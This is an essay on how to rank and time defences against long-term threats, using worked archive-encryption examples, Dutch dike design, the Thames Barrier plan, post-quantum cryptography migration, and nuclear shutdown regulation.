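Putting severity first has an awkward consequence that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for a wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. The owner thinks the chance that the stranger will keep the promise is one in a billion. The stranger raises the promised amount until a billionth of it is worth more than the wallet. If the owner decides by expected value, the owner should hand the wallet over, and should do the same for the next stranger who makes such a promise.

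A safety budget has the same weakness. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could claim all of it, leaving nothing for more ordinary threats. The correction that Ord and colleagues recommend makes this worse, because it keeps tiny probabilities from becoming negligible.

They reply that most such fears cancel out. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism neither is more likely. But the fears don't cancel out when a mechanism, however far-fetched, makes disaster more likely under one choice than the other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the threshold for taking a warning seriously should fall as the possible disaster grows. Its answer to the paradox is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That would exempt AI, but it doesn't solve the paradox for threats whose probabilities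 are tiny.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than a certainty of a modest one. A simplified version of one argument starts with a guaranteed benefit. Most people would accept a 10% smaller chance in exchange for a benefit ten times as large, or a million times as large if ten isn't enough. After 200 such trades, the chance is less than one in a billion. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original certainty. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to claim either that at some point no increase in the benefit, however vast, is worth a slightly smaller chance, or that a series of improvements doesn't always add up to an improvement, and both claims are hard to defend.

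Bounding value is one way to stop the chain. If goodness has a ceiling, benefits cannot keep growing enough to offset the falling probability, and *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a ceiling on value also blocks this kind of fanaticism. Weitzman's floor under consumption similarly limits losses. The drawback is that enormous differences hardly count near the ceiling or the floor. For example, a designer whose scale stops at a billion deaths would see no reason to prevent the next billion.

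Wilkinson's argument is stronger as philosophy than as a guide to spending, because it concerns gambles with known odds, and nobody knows the odds of a far-fetched disaster to within a factor of a thousand. A safety team can reasonably ask for a mechanism that would cause the harm and a defence that would measurably reduce it. Asteroid strikes and engineered pandemics meet both conditions, but most Pascal's muggings do not.

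### Fear, and the danger in the defence

People who concentrate on a frightening outcome tend to stop noticing how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. His paper *Probability Neglect* (2002) draws on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance, so the price rose by less than half when the probability was 99 times as high. For the same chances of losing $20, a less frightening outcome, the price rose from $1 to $18.

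The experiment doesn't show that governments overspend on catastrophes, because the students were answering hypothetical questions about a small shock, and people also treat many small risks as zero. But the experiment does suggest that a committee asked to imagine the worst case will be bad at discounting it afterwards, and that it should write down its probabilities before anyone describes the scenario in detail. Sunstein himself favours special precautions against catastrophic harm, provided that regulators consider both the likelihood and the cost.

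Guarding against one catastrophe can make another possible. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Dangerous asteroids are rare enough that even a small chance of misuse might outweigh the protection. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, found that the chance of extinction from natural threats is extremely low, an estimate fairly well supported by data, while the chance from human-made threats is much more uncertain. A permanent deflection system would reduce some of the natural risk but add to the human-made risk.

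Choosing a place of refuge involves similar conflicts. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other global disasters, found none that could withstand them all. Geographic isolation was among the most common advantages, and Australia did well against the widest range of disasters, but even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries. Closing its borders quickly helps a country against a pandemic, but the same country may depend on imports by ship if an eruption ruins its harvest.

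## Why a long-term threat may not decide the design of a first version

A threat can account for most of the expected loss over a system's life and still be the wrong one to design the first version around. Each version can prevent only the losses that depend on it, which for many threats are the losses that arise while that version is in use. If a catastrophe can't happen until the organisation has replaced the first version, strengthening that version usually won't help prevent it.

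### The archive over 30 years and over three

After ten safe years, the encrypted archive faces a 5% chance a year of broken encryption, which would cost 5,000. The chance that this happens at some point in the remaining 20 years of the archive's life is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%,$$

which makes the expected loss about 3,200.

| Threat | Expected loss over 30 years | Expected loss over the first 3 years |
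|---|---|---|
| A. Operator error | 120 | 12 |
| B. Break-in | 600 | 60 |
| C. Broken encryption | About 3,200 | 0 |

Over the archive's whole life, broken encryption causes about four-fifths of the expected loss. If the organisation had to choose one design now and keep it for 30 years, that design should guard mainly against broken encryption. But the organisation will replace the first version after three years, so that version should guard mainly against break-ins.

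If a new version comes out every three years, the fourth covers years 10 to 12. By the same arithmetic, there is about a 9.8% chance that attackers will be able to break the encryption in year 11 or 12. The expected loss is nearly 490, compared with 60 from break-ins, so the designers should make the fourth version guard mainly against broken encryption. If new encryption takes five years to choose, test and install, they need to start by the end of year 4, while the second version is in use.

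### Four conditions

Leaving a threat to a later version is reasonable only if all of these hold:

- The threat is very unlikely to cause harm during the present version's service period.
- The replacement will be ready before the threat is.
- Waiting does not make the later defence much more expensive.
- Nothing done under the present version creates delayed harm, as it would if an intruder copied encrypted records now and read them years later.

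Postponing a defence can save money even if building it later costs more. At 4% interest, 100 set aside today grows to about 142 in nine years, so waiting that long is cheaper unless the later defence costs more than about 1.4 times as much. Lock-in, where an early choice becomes very costly to change, can push the cost far above that.

### How sure the designers must be about timing

The zero in the table is a forecast, and the choice of primary threat is sensitive to it. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody breaks the encryption within the first three years. Broken encryption overtakes break-ins when

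$$5{,}000\,p > 60, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1.2\%.$$

That is about 0.4% a year, so the designers have to be almost 99% sure that the encryption will last three years.

A typical forecast of when the encryption will fail doesn't settle this. Suppose an expert thinks it has an even chance of lasting 15 years, with the same risk each year. The chance of failure in the first three years is then

$$1 - 0.5^{3/15} \approx 13\%,$$

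more than ten times the threshold. Another expert might also give an even chance of 15 years but see almost no risk in the first ten, and on that view break-ins should still come first. The designers should ask their experts about the next three years directly.

The 1.2% threshold also compares only the sizes of the threats, and the designers are choosing between designs. The design built around break-ins, which halves them, has a three-year total of 58 before counting broken encryption. Suppose that a design built around the encryption costs 10, prevents nine-tenths of the loss from broken encryption and leaves the other two threats as they are. It has the lower total when

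$$82 + 500\,p < 58 + 5{,}000\,p,$$

which is true once $p$ exceeds about 0.53%. The threshold falls by more than half because this design is so much better at stopping its own threat.

### If the replacement is late

Suppose the second version is never funded and the first stays in use. After ten years, break-ins have an expected cost of 200 and broken encryption still has none. By the end of year 11, the expected costs are 220 for break-ins and 250 for broken encryption. On the designers' forecast, the replacement could therefore be seven years late without changing which threat the first version should mainly guard against. If it were eight years late, broken encryption would become the larger threat, and the first version was not designed to withstand it.

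This comfortable margin exists only because the designers expect ten safe years. If they expected four, a two-year delay would reverse the order.

### The hundred-year flood

Flood engineers have long considered how a structure's lifespan affects the events it may be exposed to. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood that large in $n$ years is $1 - 0.99^n$.

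| Years in use | Chance of at least one 100-year flood |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

A temporary dam that keeps a building site dry for three years has a 3% chance of meeting a flood expected about once in 100 years. A wall meant to stand for 50 years would need to withstand a flood expected only about once in 1,660 years to have the same chance of failing during its life. Builders can therefore reasonably make the temporary dam lower than the wall.

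A rare disaster can keep its place on the list even when the service period is short. If a threat has a constant rate, a shorter period reduces its expected loss in the same proportion as everything else. The archive's expected loss from break-ins is five times its expected loss from operator errors, whether the period is three years or 30.

For example, suppose the archive's building also had a 0.1% chance each year of a flood that would cost 100,000. The chance of a flood in the first three years would be only about 0.3%, but the expected loss would be 300, five times the figure for break-ins. The designers of each of the ten versions could dismiss a flood as unlikely in their three years, and then no version would ever guard against it. So the more severe a threat is, the less likely it must be before a first version can set it aside. In this case, break-ins would come first only if the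 chance of a flood over three years were below 0.06%.

A defence belongs in a later version when the threat comes later or grows. The threat from sea floods in low-lying countries grows because the sea rises, the land sinks, and people build more valuable property behind the dikes.

### Van Dantzig's dikes

In the Netherlands, a storm on 1 February 1953 broke dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there. The government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig (1956) published the method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

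High tides recorded at Hook of Holland since 1888 showed no practical upper limit. The chance of a higher tide shrank by the same factor with each extra metre. Since no dike could be high enough for every flood, van Dantzig looked for the height with the lowest total cost.

Let $p_0$ be the yearly chance that the sea rises above the present dike, and $V$ the value of everything a flood would destroy. If engineers raise the dike by $X$ metres, the yearly chance falls to $p_0 e^{-\alpha X}$, where $\alpha$ measures how quickly high tides become rare. The work costs a fixed sum $I_0$ plus $k$ for each metre. A fund earning interest at a rate $\delta$ would need to hold $p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}/\delta$ to pay for all future floods on average, so the total to minimise is

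$$I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{\delta}.$$

The best height is the one where another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the flood damage it prevents:

$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{\alpha\, p_0 V}{\delta k}\right)$$

For the dikes protecting Central Holland, which contains large parts of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, van Dantzig's most cautious figures were a yearly chance of 0.0038, an $\alpha$ of 2.6 per metre, possible damage of 20 billion guilders and a cost of 42 million guilders for each metre of added height. With interest at 2% after subtracting economic growth, this simple formula gives an increase of 2.1 metres. Van Dantzig then allowed for dikes sinking relative to the sea and needing restoration every 75 years. This raised the increase to about 2.5 metres, for a total height of 6.73 metres above the reference sea level. He thought it too pessimistic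 to assume the worst about everything at once, and settled on a total height of roughly 6 metres.

The damage figure included a doubling to cover lives and other losses that have no price. Van Dantzig said the authorities, not scientists, should choose this factor. Each extra metre of dike height makes a flood about 13 times rarer, so doubling the severity adds only 27 centimetres to the best height. People could therefore disagree widely about the value of a life and still build nearly the same dike.

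The more doubtful figures were forecasts, such as those for interest rates, economic growth and the rise of the sea over centuries. The 75-year restorations made the first dike's design depend somewhat less on these forecasts, because it did not have to be high enough for all future sinking.

### When to raise a dike

Van Dantzig had calculated how much to raise the dikes but not when, because after the 1953 flood they obviously had to be raised at once. Half a century later, Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, studied both questions for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau and found a mistake in Van Dantzig's work. Van Dantzig had left future sinking to future restorations, but had made the first raising cover all future growth in wealth. Applying his formula again after 75 years would have given a different plan from the one he had assumed.

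Eijgenraam corrected this by letting the expected yearly loss rise to an upper limit, raising the dike enough to cut the loss to a lower limit, and then repeating the cycle. As the country gets richer, a flood does more damage, so each raising has to make floods rarer than the last one did. With van Dantzig's cautious figures for Central Holland, the two plans compare as follows.

| | Van Dantzig | Eijgenraam |
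|---|---|---|
| First raising | 248 cm | 236 cm |
| Each later raising | 75 cm | 129 cm |
| Time between raisings | 75 years | 73 years |

The first dike hardly changes, while the later ones have to do much more than van Dantzig had planned.

Deciding when to build requires a stricter test than whether the work is worth its cost. Suppose a dike authority can raise a dike for €100 million, which would prevent €3 million of expected damage in the first year and 2% more each year after that. At 4% interest, these benefits are worth €150 million today, so building now gives a gain of €50 million. But postponing the work for a year saves €4 million in interest and adds only €3 million in expected damage. The authority should wait until the yearly benefit reaches €4 million, in about 14 years. Waiting raises the gain to about €56 million in today's money, after counting the extra flood risk in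 the meantime.

Van Dantzig's separate forecasts proved unreliable. His cautious case assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year and that the sea would rise by a metre a century relative to the land. Over the next 50 years the Dutch economy grew by roughly 3.8% a year, and the sea rose at about 22 centimetres a century. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so expected flood losses grew by 4.4% a year, close to the 4.6% he had assumed. His cautious answer was about right, partly by luck, and the 6 metres he thought reasonable was too low. The legal design level of 1958 was lower still, at 5 metres.

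Later work applied the same reasoning to dikes whose sections differ in strength and cost. In *A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights*, Brekelmans, Roos and colleagues (2014) calculated the cheapest 300-year plan for 12 areas, each enclosed by its own ring of dikes. Only five needed work immediately. Work on the others could wait between 7 and 140 years, including 36 years for Central Holland, the most valuable area in the country. Brekelmans and colleagues credit the project with saving €7.8 billion. According to *Optimal strategies for flood prevention* (Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017), the Dutch government accepted flood standards based on this approach in its Delta Programme 2015.

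These plans still depend on a long forecast, but the authority commits money only to the work due now. If the sea rises more slowly than expected, the authority can postpone the later work.

### The Thames Estuary

The 1953 storm also flooded parts of England and led to the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London that opened in 1984. The barrier closes against storm tides. The Environment Agency, which runs it, is following a plan called Thames Estuary 2100 that fixes how high the defences must be at each stage but allows the dates to move. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines:

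| Deadline | Work |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some defences downstream of the barrier by 30 to 60 cm, and decide what will follow the present barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have an upgraded or new barrier working, and raise downstream defences by a further 100 to 150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships |

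The last two barriers in the table are a clear example of leaving a long-term threat to a later version. The agency expects to need a second set of gates by 2120 whatever it chooses for 2070. It still considers them too expensive to justify on present projections of sea level, so it is not designing the 2070 barrier around conditions in 2120. It does plan to secure land at the possible sites before choosing one, because land along the estuary is in great demand and securing it early is a fairly cheap way to keep the later defence affordable.

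The dates change in response to measurements. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, every five years staff check the sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes at risk, and every ten years they update the plan. The first five-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected.

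The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for raising upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the next barrier from 2050 to 2040. Faster sea-level rise was not the main reason. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the ten-year review found the sea rising about as fast as the original plan expected, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often, which tracking sea level alone would not have shown. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides.

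The latest check is a 15-year monitoring review. The Environment Agency added a summary of it to the plan's main page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on 6 August 2026. Later that month The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than expected, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

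If construction takes 30 years, a decision in 2040 would produce a barrier in 2070, with no time to spare. To have one by 2060, the agency would need to start by 2030, and to have one by 2050, it should have started in 2020. Waiting for measurements works only if they give enough warning to build the replacement in time. The agency's reviews have been a good way to detect change, but there is now doubt about whether the agency has detected it early enough.

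### Risks of a state and risks of a transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished risks that grow with the time spent in some state from risks that come with a single transition. Asteroids are a risk of the first kind, since a civilisation that cannot deflect them faces the danger every year. His main example of the second kind was the arrival of machines much more intelligent than people. A transition may be no safer for being quick. Delaying it adds to the first kind of risk, but can reduce the second if people use the time to prepare well.

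For the archive, break-ins are a risk of the first kind, adding a loss of 20 for every year it runs. Moving all the records to the next version is a transition, and a mistake could destroy them whether the old version had been in use for three years or thirteen. A short service period makes break-ins during that version less likely but doesn't make the move safer.

Frequent replacement also means more moves from one version to the next. Ten versions in 30 years require nine moves. If each move had a 1% chance of a mistake that caused a loss of 5,000, the expected loss from the moves would be about 450, not far below the 600 from break-ins. An organisation that relies on frequent replacement to deal with long-term threats has to count this loss, and may do better with fewer versions that last longer.

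### When to start work on a distant threat

Designers can leave a threat out of the first version without ignoring it for three years. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord considered which kinds of work on a distant catastrophe are most valuable when done early.

The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may learn that another was worse, that a different remedy was better, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

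Ord gave four reasons for starting some kinds of work early. A change of direction is more valuable the sooner it comes. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer. Money can earn a return and early supporters can recruit others, so an hour spent on growth might produce a hundred hours of work later. And some projects have stages that must be done in order, as a builder must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. The Thames Barrier suggests that large public works can need much longer lead times.

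He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most specialised research for later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a danger was real or persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

Ord's general argument is convincing, but his application of it to AI depended on a date. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. As with the archive's encryption, a median gives little information about the early years. An expert who gives even odds by 2040 may also see a substantial chance by 2025. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

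For the archive, his reasoning supports spending a little during the first three years on a specialist who follows new attacks on encryption and can warn the designers if the current encryption seems likely to stay safe for only five years instead of ten. The designers can wait to choose the new encryption until they know more about what it must resist.

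## When a first version must guard against a long-term threat anyway

A specialist who follows new attacks on encryption cannot protect records that somebody has already taken. An intruder can copy the archive's encrypted files during the first three years, store them cheaply, and open them once a way of breaking the encryption exists. By then the organisation may have moved its own records to better encryption, but the intruder's copy will still use the old kind.

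### Copying now and reading later

Suppose there is a 3% chance that somebody copies the archive while the first version is in use, and that exposing the records would cost 5,000 at any time in the 30 years. The old encryption has a 64% chance of becoming breakable in that time, so the expected loss is

$$0.03 \times 0.64 \times 5{,}000 \approx 96.$$

Break-ins have an expected loss of 60 over the same three years. The designers had given broken encryption an expected loss of zero because they counted only the harm that would occur in those years. Once they add the delayed harm, broken encryption is the larger threat, and it remains so as long as the chance of copying is above about 1.9%.

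Counting copying also changes which design is best. Without it, the three-year total was 58 for the design built around break-ins and 82 for the one built around encryption. If the measures against break-ins also halve the chance of copying, that design's total rises to 58 + 48 = 106. The encryption design prevents nine-tenths of the loss from broken encryption, so its total rises only to about 82 + 10 = 92.

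The organisation can't get the 3% from its own incident records, because copying leaves the original files in place and may never be noticed. It can better judge how long the stolen data will stay sensitive. If the data would be harmless after year 12, there is only about a 10% chance that the encryption will be broken before then. The expected loss from copying falls to about 15, and break-ins again rank first.

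### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca has a well-known rule for this problem, which he applied to the threat from quantum computers. Most secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In the two main kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that large.

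In the rule that Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, set out, $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and $z$ is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

$$x + y > z.$$

The last data to go out under the old encryption leave in year $y$ and must stay secret until year $x + y$. If the break comes before then, anyone who copied them can read them too early. The latest safe time to start replacing the encryption is therefore $z - x - y$ years from now. With invented figures:

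| Use | Secrecy needed ($x$) | Replacement time ($y$) | Time until the break ($z$) | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 25 years | 5 years | 15 years | 15 years ago |
| Card numbers | 3 years | 5 years | 15 years | In 7 years |
| Signatures on logins | 0 years | 5 years | 15 years | In 10 years |

A digital signature proves who sent a message or issued a piece of software. It doesn't hide information, and a forgery has to fool whoever is checking it at the time. A quantum computer built in 2041 can't forge a login in 2026, so signatures can usually be replaced later than encryption. The exception is equipment that lasts a long time. If a satellite checks its software updates against a key fixed in a chip, it will depend on that key for the rest of its operating life, which $y$ has to include.

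Even ordinary systems often take a long time to replace. An organisation can dismiss a corrupt employee or patch a bug once it finds the problem, but Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that broken cryptography has no quick fix unless a replacement is ready, and that developing one generally takes years.

Mosca's inequality is a good way to find data that need attention early, but it treats $z$ as known. Unlike expected loss, it also leaves out how likely anyone is to copy the data and how much harm that would do. An organisation with little data worth stealing may therefore have more urgent problems even if it fails Mosca's test by 20 years.

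France's cybersecurity agency decided who should move first based on how long their data had to stay secret. In the first phase of its plan, according to Quarkslab, the agency recommended the new cryptography only for data that had to stay confidential after 2030.

### What Signal did first

The messaging service Signal also began by guarding against a delayed harm. Its announcement, *Quantum Resistance and the Signal Protocol* (ehrenkret, 2023), reported forecasts for a dangerous quantum computer that ranged from a couple of years to more than 30, with some people expecting it never to arrive. Signal acted without choosing among these forecasts because an attacker could already be recording messages to decrypt later.

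In *The PQ Transition at Signal* (Schmidt, 2025), a Signal engineer explained that the service ranked its projects by comparing the harm each would prevent with the effort and risk of doing it.

| Project | Who is at risk without it | Effort and risk | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the start of each conversation from copying | All users | Low | Released in 2023 |
| Keep renewing that protection during a conversation | People whose devices an attacker has broken into | Significant effort, manageable risk | Announced in October 2025 |
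| Protect authentication | Potentially all users, once a quantum computer exists | Moderate | In research in June 2025 |

The first project was a protocol called PQXDH. When two people start a conversation, their phones have to agree on a secret key without sending it. Under the old protocol, the phones did three or four elliptic-curve calculations and mixed the results into one key. With PQXDH, the sender's phone also creates a random secret and encrypts it with a "post-quantum" algorithm, meant to withstand quantum computers. Both phones mix that secret into the key, so an eavesdropper has to break both kinds of cryptography. The opening exchange grew from hundreds of bytes to thousands, which Signal considered acceptable.

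Kret and Schmidt (2023) say in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* that PQXDH's authentication, the check that the other person is who they seem to be, "is not quantum-secure". Someone with a working quantum computer could calculate a user's private identity key and impersonate that user. But the attacker would need the computer when the conversation started, so copying messages in 2023 would not help.

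Signal also had a technical reason to wait. It wants its users to be able to deny a conversation, so neither person should end up with cryptographic proof of what the other wrote. Authenticating people with ordinary signatures would weaken that deniability. In 2023 Kret and Schmidt called post-quantum authentication with deniability an open research problem. Two years later Schmidt thought a design project would probably succeed, so waiting had made the work easier. But while it waited for post-quantum identities, Signal couldn't upgrade much of its other cryptography.

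The second project shows why Signal didn't do everything at once. Signal's protocol keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so an attacker who breaks into a phone once can't read everything sent afterwards. Attaching full post-quantum keys to every message would have made a typical short message 35 times as large. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes how Signal instead sends the keys in small pieces. The receiving phone can rebuild a key from any large enough set of pieces, so an attacker can't stop the process by blocking one of them. With this method the message is only 1.6 times as large, but the keys change less often.

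### Encryption and signatures in 2026

The wider Internet has followed the same order. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, reported in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that post-quantum encryption protected over two-thirds of browser traffic to its network, while the move to post-quantum authentication had "only just begun". *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a study by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, which also found that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping while signatures lagged.

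Replacing signatures is becoming urgent. In April 2026, after research suggested that quantum computers could break current cryptography sooner than expected, Cloudflare (2026) set 2029 as its target for full post-quantum security, including authentication. Fierce Network's *Q-Day just got closer* reports that the company now puts authentication ahead of protection against copying, which it had largely finished. This shift is consistent with Mosca's inequality. Signatures could wait when $z$ was 15 or 20 years, but not if $z$ is three or four years and replacement takes about as long. A forged login would let an attacker into a live system immediately.

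NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) lists the milestones for US federal agencies as 2030 for key establishment, which protects secrecy, and 2031 for signatures. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, at every key size it now approves, and disallow them after 2035. Meeting these deadlines won't protect data that attackers copy before an agency switches, so for data that must stay secret for decades, the deadlines are already too late if attackers are collecting it now.

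### The goal the Internet's designers ranked last

Copying harms people directly. Lock-in works more slowly, by making a later defence so expensive that it arrives late or only in part. The Internet is a good example because one of its architects, David Clark, published the order of its design goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main aim was to connect existing networks. Below that came seven goals, in order of importance:

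1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The Internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. The people running it can account for the resources used.

Clark wrote that a different order of priorities would have produced a different architecture. The US military paid for the work, and in a war it would care more about keeping messages moving than about knowing who had used what. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have put accountability near the top.

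Because of the first goal, the gateways inside the network forward each packet separately and keep no record of the conversation it belongs to. Only the computers at the two ends keep that information, so a gateway can fail without ending the conversation. But the lack of records also makes it hard for a gateway to identify who is responsible for a packet. Clark used "accountability" mainly to mean measuring use, and protection against dishonest users was not a separate goal on his list.

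Adding security to the internet later has taken decades. A sender can put a false return address on a packet, which makes some attacks hard to trace. Engineers published a recommended filter in 2000, but it mostly protects networks other than the one that installs it, so operators have little incentive to use it. Networks also tend to accept the routes that other networks announce. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced a false route that spread abroad and cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours. The system that turns names into addresses dates from 1983, but its first standard for signed answers came in 1997. Operators signed the top level in 2010, and most domain names are still unsigned.

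Clark's colleagues may still have ranked the goals correctly, because a network that demanded proof of identity from every machine might never have spread. Some security was also fairly easy to add later. In the mid-1990s Netscape introduced encrypted web pages by changing browsers and web servers but not the machines in between. Return addresses and routes are much harder to secure because thousands of independent networks have to cooperate. A designer who ranks a goal last should therefore check whether adding it later would require everyone to change at once.

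### Fifteen years to a rule on reactor shutdown

Refitting can be very hard even for a single regulator with legal power over every owner. American nuclear regulators had this problem when they addressed the risk that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail during a routine disturbance that required it.

In January 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety, warned that the shutdown system of a boiling-water reactor would probably fail at least once in 10,000 demands because of common-cause failures. At ten disturbances a year, that is at least one failed shutdown in every 1,000 reactor-years. Manufacturers claimed failure rates at least a hundred times lower. Nobody had enough operating experience to settle the matter, and the regulators' staff kept changing their position, as Giachetti recounts.

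| Date | What the staff wanted |
|---|---|
| September 1970 | Owners show that a plant could survive a failed shutdown, or make the shutdown system much more reliable |
| April 1972 | Much the same, with the option of changing the plant so that it could survive |
| September 1973 | Future plants have two independent shutdown systems, but need not survive a failed shutdown |
| October 1975 | Future plants survive a failed shutdown, as in 1972 |
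| April 1978 | Tougher requirements, including a different design of control rod for the second system |
| Early 1979 | Mainly circuit changes for plants already built or under construction |
| Early 1980 | Stricter requirements, after Three Mile Island |
| September 1980 | A rule close to the 1970 position |

The owners and manufacturers mostly objected to changing plants that already existed. In February 1971 General Electric proposed a backup for a planned boiling-water reactor at Newbold Island. The backup would automatically stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, which slows the chain reaction. A month later General Electric and the owner of the Quad Cities reactors, whose operating licences were still pending, said those reactors did not need it. Many operators did not install the automatic version until the NRC ordered them to in February 1980.

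The industry argued that the changes were expensive and unjustified, and cited WASH-1400's finding that failed shutdowns contributed little to the risk. That was a selective reading, because the finding was true of Surry but not of Peach Bottom. In 1978 the NRC's staff estimated that failed shutdowns would have unacceptable consequences about once in 5,000 reactor-years, 200 times their target rate.

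Two incidents then made the danger harder to dismiss. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama failed to go all the way in. The failures at Salem followed in February 1983. Operators there intervened within 30 seconds each time, and Westinghouse plants like Salem had seemed relatively well placed to cope. General Electric had worried that operators of its boiling-water reactors would have only a few seconds.

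The NRC published its final rule in June 1984, more than 15 years after Epler's letter. The rule largely adopted a proposal from the utilities, with some additions. Most plants had until their second refuelling to comply, and owners of older plants could ask for an exemption on several grounds, including a short remaining plant life. The United States had fewer than 20 power reactors when Epler wrote and more than 80 when the rule appeared, so waiting had multiplied the number of plants to refit.

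No American core melted because of a failed shutdown in those years, but this is only weak support for the industry's view. Even if the staff's 1978 rate was right, there was only about a 15% chance of an accident with unacceptable consequences in the roughly 800 reactor-years up to 1985.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general form of this problem. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

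The shutdown dispute fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. The staff had a workable answer in 1970 and came back to it several times, but they had no proof of how often shutdown systems would fail. Such failures are rare, so waiting was a poor way to get that proof. A regulator who insists on proof of how often a rare failure happens before acting may get it only after the industry has built most of its plants.

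Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than trying harder to predict the future.

### Paying a little for later change

Guarding a first version against a long-term threat often means leaving room for a defence without building it yet. In cryptography, designers usually do this by making the algorithm replaceable. The software labels each key or file with the algorithm it uses, and calls the algorithm through a standard interface instead of naming it throughout the code. In PQXDH, for example, an application chooses its elliptic curve, hash function and post-quantum algorithm as separate parameters, and Kret and Schmidt recommend starting each encoded public key with a byte that identifies its type.

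Suppose labels and a tool for re-encrypting files would cost the archive 3 now and cut the cost of changing its encryption in nine years from 100 to 40. At 4% interest, that saving of 60 is worth about 42 today, so the labels and tool are worth buying if the chance of needing the change is above about 7%. The archive expects to change its encryption anyway, so the chance is well above that.

Replaceable algorithms have other drawbacks. Engineers have to test every combination they allow and leave enough space for new keys, which may be far larger than the old ones. The post-quantum public key that Signal uses to renew its protection takes up 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the elliptic-curve equivalent.

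Old algorithms are also hard to remove. Cloudflare will keep accepting the old cryptography on websites for now so that older browsers still work, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. An attacker may then trick two modern computers into using the weaker option, so Cloudflare needs extra protection against these "downgrade" attacks. Signal has an easier task because it controls the app at both ends. It planned to refuse the old protocol for new conversations once everyone had had time to update.

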